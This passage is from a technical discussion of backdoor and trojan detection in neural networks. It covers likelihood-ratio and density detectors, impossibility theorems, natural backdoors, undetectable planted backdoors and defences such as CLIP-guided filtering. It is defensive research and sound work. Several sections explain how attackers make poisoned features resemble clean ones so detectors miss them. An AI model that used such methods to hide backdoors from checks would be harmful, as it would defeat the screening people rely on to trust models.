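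$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

For a single sample that is either clean or poisoned ($N = 1$, $\gamma = 1$), a distance of 0.2 means an error rate of at least 40%. For 1,000 samples with 1% poison, the lower bound on the error rate is below zero, so it does not limit how accurate a detector can be. Many small differences can together provide clear evidence that the dataset contains poison, without showing which samples are poisoned.

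### Half of the best test

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of clean and trojaned activation vectors. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best score for telling the two apart is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(\phi(x))}{p_0(\phi(x))}$$

Flagging inputs with a high ratio of trojaned density $p_1$ to clean density gives the highest true positive rate possible at any given false positive rate. A kernel density estimate built from clean samples gives only the clean density. Ranking inputs by low clean density gives the same order as the ratio if $p_1$ is constant, meaning trojaned inputs are equally likely to land anywhere in the space. Distances to the clean mean or to the nearest clean sample also don't account for $p_1$.

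This does little harm if the trigger pushes activations far outside the clean range, as the white square did in the traffic-sign network of Wang and colleagues, but it does a lot of harm if the trojaned inputs form a tight cluster among the clean ones. Suppose one neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs of the target class, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 on trojaned inputs. Also suppose the defender knows the clean density exactly.

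| Score | Activations flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Trojaned inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean density | Below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 5% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio | Between 0.44 and 0.56 | 4.2% | 99.7% |

The clean and trojaned distributions are easy to separate, with a total variation distance of about 0.96. But the clean density at 0.5 is 88% of its maximum, so the trojaned inputs look more normal than 62% of clean inputs do. This gives the density score an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. More clean samples would not help, because the example already uses a perfect estimate of the clean density.

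No other score based on clean data alone can solve the problem in general. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* proves this for a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly and has the training data. The reasoning resembles the birthday paradox. Suppose clean data take a huge number of values, all equally likely, and poisoned data take only a random 0.1% of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a defender who doesn't know which 0.1% the attacker uses sees only values that also occur in clean data, so nothing looks odd until a value repeats.

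For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a detector needs more than $10^{3697}$ training samples to keep the error rate at 10% against every possible attack, even when the two distributions overlap this little. A corollary extends the result to flagging single inputs. Detectors often work in practice because real triggers follow much simpler rules than the worst-case attack behind these numbers. But the theorem rules out a detector that works without any assumption about the attack. Kernel density detection assumes that trojaned inputs lie where clean ones are rare.

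### Where the missing density could come from

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about training data in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They show that without some knowledge of how the data are structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, a network may learn that water in the background suggests a ship, and the statistics alone don't distinguish that kind of clue from a sticker that suggests a speed limit. They therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derive a detector with guarantees from that assumption. A screener who has only the finished network can't use this detector, and a weak backdoor may not satisfy the assumption.

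Known trojaned inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack on the same network, would give the most direct estimate of $p_1$. Li and colleagues instead used an estimated trigger to model trojaned activations for their in-flight detector. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses a related idea to repair a network, reconstructing the changes that a trigger causes in the last hidden layer. In both cases, if the reconstruction is wrong, the numerator will be wrong too.

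A large batch of unlabelled inputs can also help. If a share $\pi$ of the incoming inputs is trojaned, the density of all incoming activations is $q = (1-\pi)\,p_0 + \pi\,p_1$, and dividing by the clean density gives

$$\frac{q}{p_0} = 1 - \pi + \pi\,\Lambda$$

This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as $\Lambda$, so the defender doesn't need labels or knowledge of $\pi$. In the one-neuron example, a defender who receives 10,000 clean inputs should expect about 422 activations between 0.44 and 0.56. If 100 of the inputs are trojaned, the expected number rises to about 518, an increase far larger than the normal chance variation of about 20.

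A single trojaned input raises the count by only one, which is too small a change to notice. Spectral signatures miss poisoned examples when they are rare for much the same reason. The defender also has to find the crowded interval, which is easy with one neuron and very hard with 512.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some triggers work on networks that no attacker has touched. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet for what they call natural backdoors. A model has one if a fixed way of altering inputs makes the model assign most of them to a chosen class, while a person would still classify them correctly. They found 315, at least one in every model.

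In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. In a classifier of film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of the test reviews. The most successful kind of alteration, however, replaced half of the picture with part of another image, and it is debatable whether a person would still see the same thing. Warping the image as WaNet does rarely worked on models that had not been trained for it, with an average success rate of 31.5% on CIFAR-10.

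Tao and colleagues trace these backdoors mainly to the training data. They constructed triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different architectures, where most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The models had apparently learned the same superficial features from the same images.

They then applied activation clustering to the last hidden layers of ImageNet models. For each class, they computed the silhouette score once for clean images alone and once for clean images mixed with images carrying a natural trigger. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. They think this happens because a natural trigger uses features the model has learned from ordinary images, so it produces ordinary activations.

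The experiment does not prove that the activations overlap. The silhouette score had already failed on one of the backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted, even though retraining still exposed the poison. But STRIP, which uses predictions instead of activations, also did badly. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, it missed at least 20% of images with a small natural trigger on 17 of 20 models. For kernel density, the closest evidence comes from the universal adversarial perturbations that Jin and colleagues tested, which also need no planted backdoor. Kernel density detected them well on digits but poorly on traffic signs.

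Retraining may work better than screening against natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on images with small patches generated during training. The success rate of such patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The retraining had no effect on triggers that replace half the image.

### Informed attackers and the limits of theory

An attacker who controls training can reduce the difference that activation-based detectors measure. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a trainer can plant backdoors in a certain class of deep networks so that no test, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power, can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof does not cover the detection of individual trojaned inputs.

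Detecting backdoored inputs is a separate problem because the defender also has the suspicious input as evidence. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse it as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function that labels inputs 0 or 1, and the distribution its inputs come from. The trigger is then drawn at random from this distribution. The attacker replaces the function with one that labels the trigger differently but changes the labels of at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

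Measuring how unusual the input is would be useless here because the trigger comes from the same distribution as clean inputs. The defender can check the label instead.

1. Draw a random set of inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the input in question.
3. Repeat with new random sets and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote differs from the label that the suspect function gives.

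The altered function is still right almost everywhere, so a small random set of examples will rarely contain an altered label. The number of examples needed to predict labels accurately depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible combination. With a VC dimension of 10 and 999 examples, some prediction method errs at most 1% of the time. If the attacker has changed one label in 100,000, only about 1% of such sets contain a changed label. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's success approaches certainty exactly when $\varepsilon$, the fraction of labels changed, is much smaller than one over the VC dimension.

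This supports the idea behind Fu and colleagues' second check, which also compares the network's label with that of a classifier trained on clean examples. It does not guarantee that the check will work on real networks, because real attackers choose their triggers, while the attacker in the game must accept a random one. If the attacker in the game could choose the trigger, defence would be impossible. The defender may also need an impractical amount of computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector exists for the class of all functions that moderate-size circuits can compute.

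### Adding evidence

Defenders have responded to these failures by using more than one measurement. The benefit depends on how they combine the measurements. Suppose two independent measurements each have a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts their means. The table gives the share of trojaned inputs caught at an overall false positive rate of 5%.

| Shift in the two measurements | First measurement alone | Flag if either is high | Flag if the sum is high |
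|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 26% | 31% | 41% |
| 3 and 0 | 91% | 86% | 68% |

Adding the measurements works best if the trigger affects both a little. If it affects only one, checking them separately works better, because the sum also includes noise from the other. DAN takes the largest deviation over all layers of a text classifier, which suits triggers that stand out in a few layers. Averaging the deviations is better suited to triggers that affect many layers slightly.

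However, the layers of a network are not independent. If the two measurements in the first row have a correlation of 0.8, their sum catches only 28%, hardly more than one measurement alone. Reading several layers helps mainly because an earlier layer may show a difference more clearly than the last hidden layer, as Jebreel and colleagues found on traffic signs.

Higher-order statistics, such as the Gram matrices of Beatrix, can expose unusual combinations of activations that are individually ordinary. If a combination involves two neurons, a kernel density estimate over just those two would also detect it, but in an estimate over 512 neurons, variation in the other 510 could hide it. The product of the two activations isolates the combination, but the method must compute a very large number of products, most of which contain no evidence of the trigger. Such statistics can reveal sample-specific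 triggers that simpler comparisons miss, but they can't recover information that the layer no longer contains.

Evidence from outside the suspect network avoids that limit. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a way to clean training data by examining each sample with both the suspect model and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. Altering the suspect model's behaviour does not alter CLIP's. In a test with an attack designed to evade this defence, many poisoned samples escaped detection. Most of these had a faint trigger, and the defence caught most samples with a strong one.

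A defender who trains the network can prevent the backdoor from forming. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defence steers poisoned and clean samples into different branches of the network during training. The paper tests it on CIFAR-10 against an attack meant to make the features of poisoned and clean samples alike. The defence cut the attack's success rate on trojaned inputs from 80.8% to 1.9% and raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 90.0%. The paper's explanation is that the attack needs a special training objective to conceal itself, and the defender does not use it. Someone who downloads a finished network does not control its training, and has to work with whatever difference between poisoned and clean samples the attacker's training has left.
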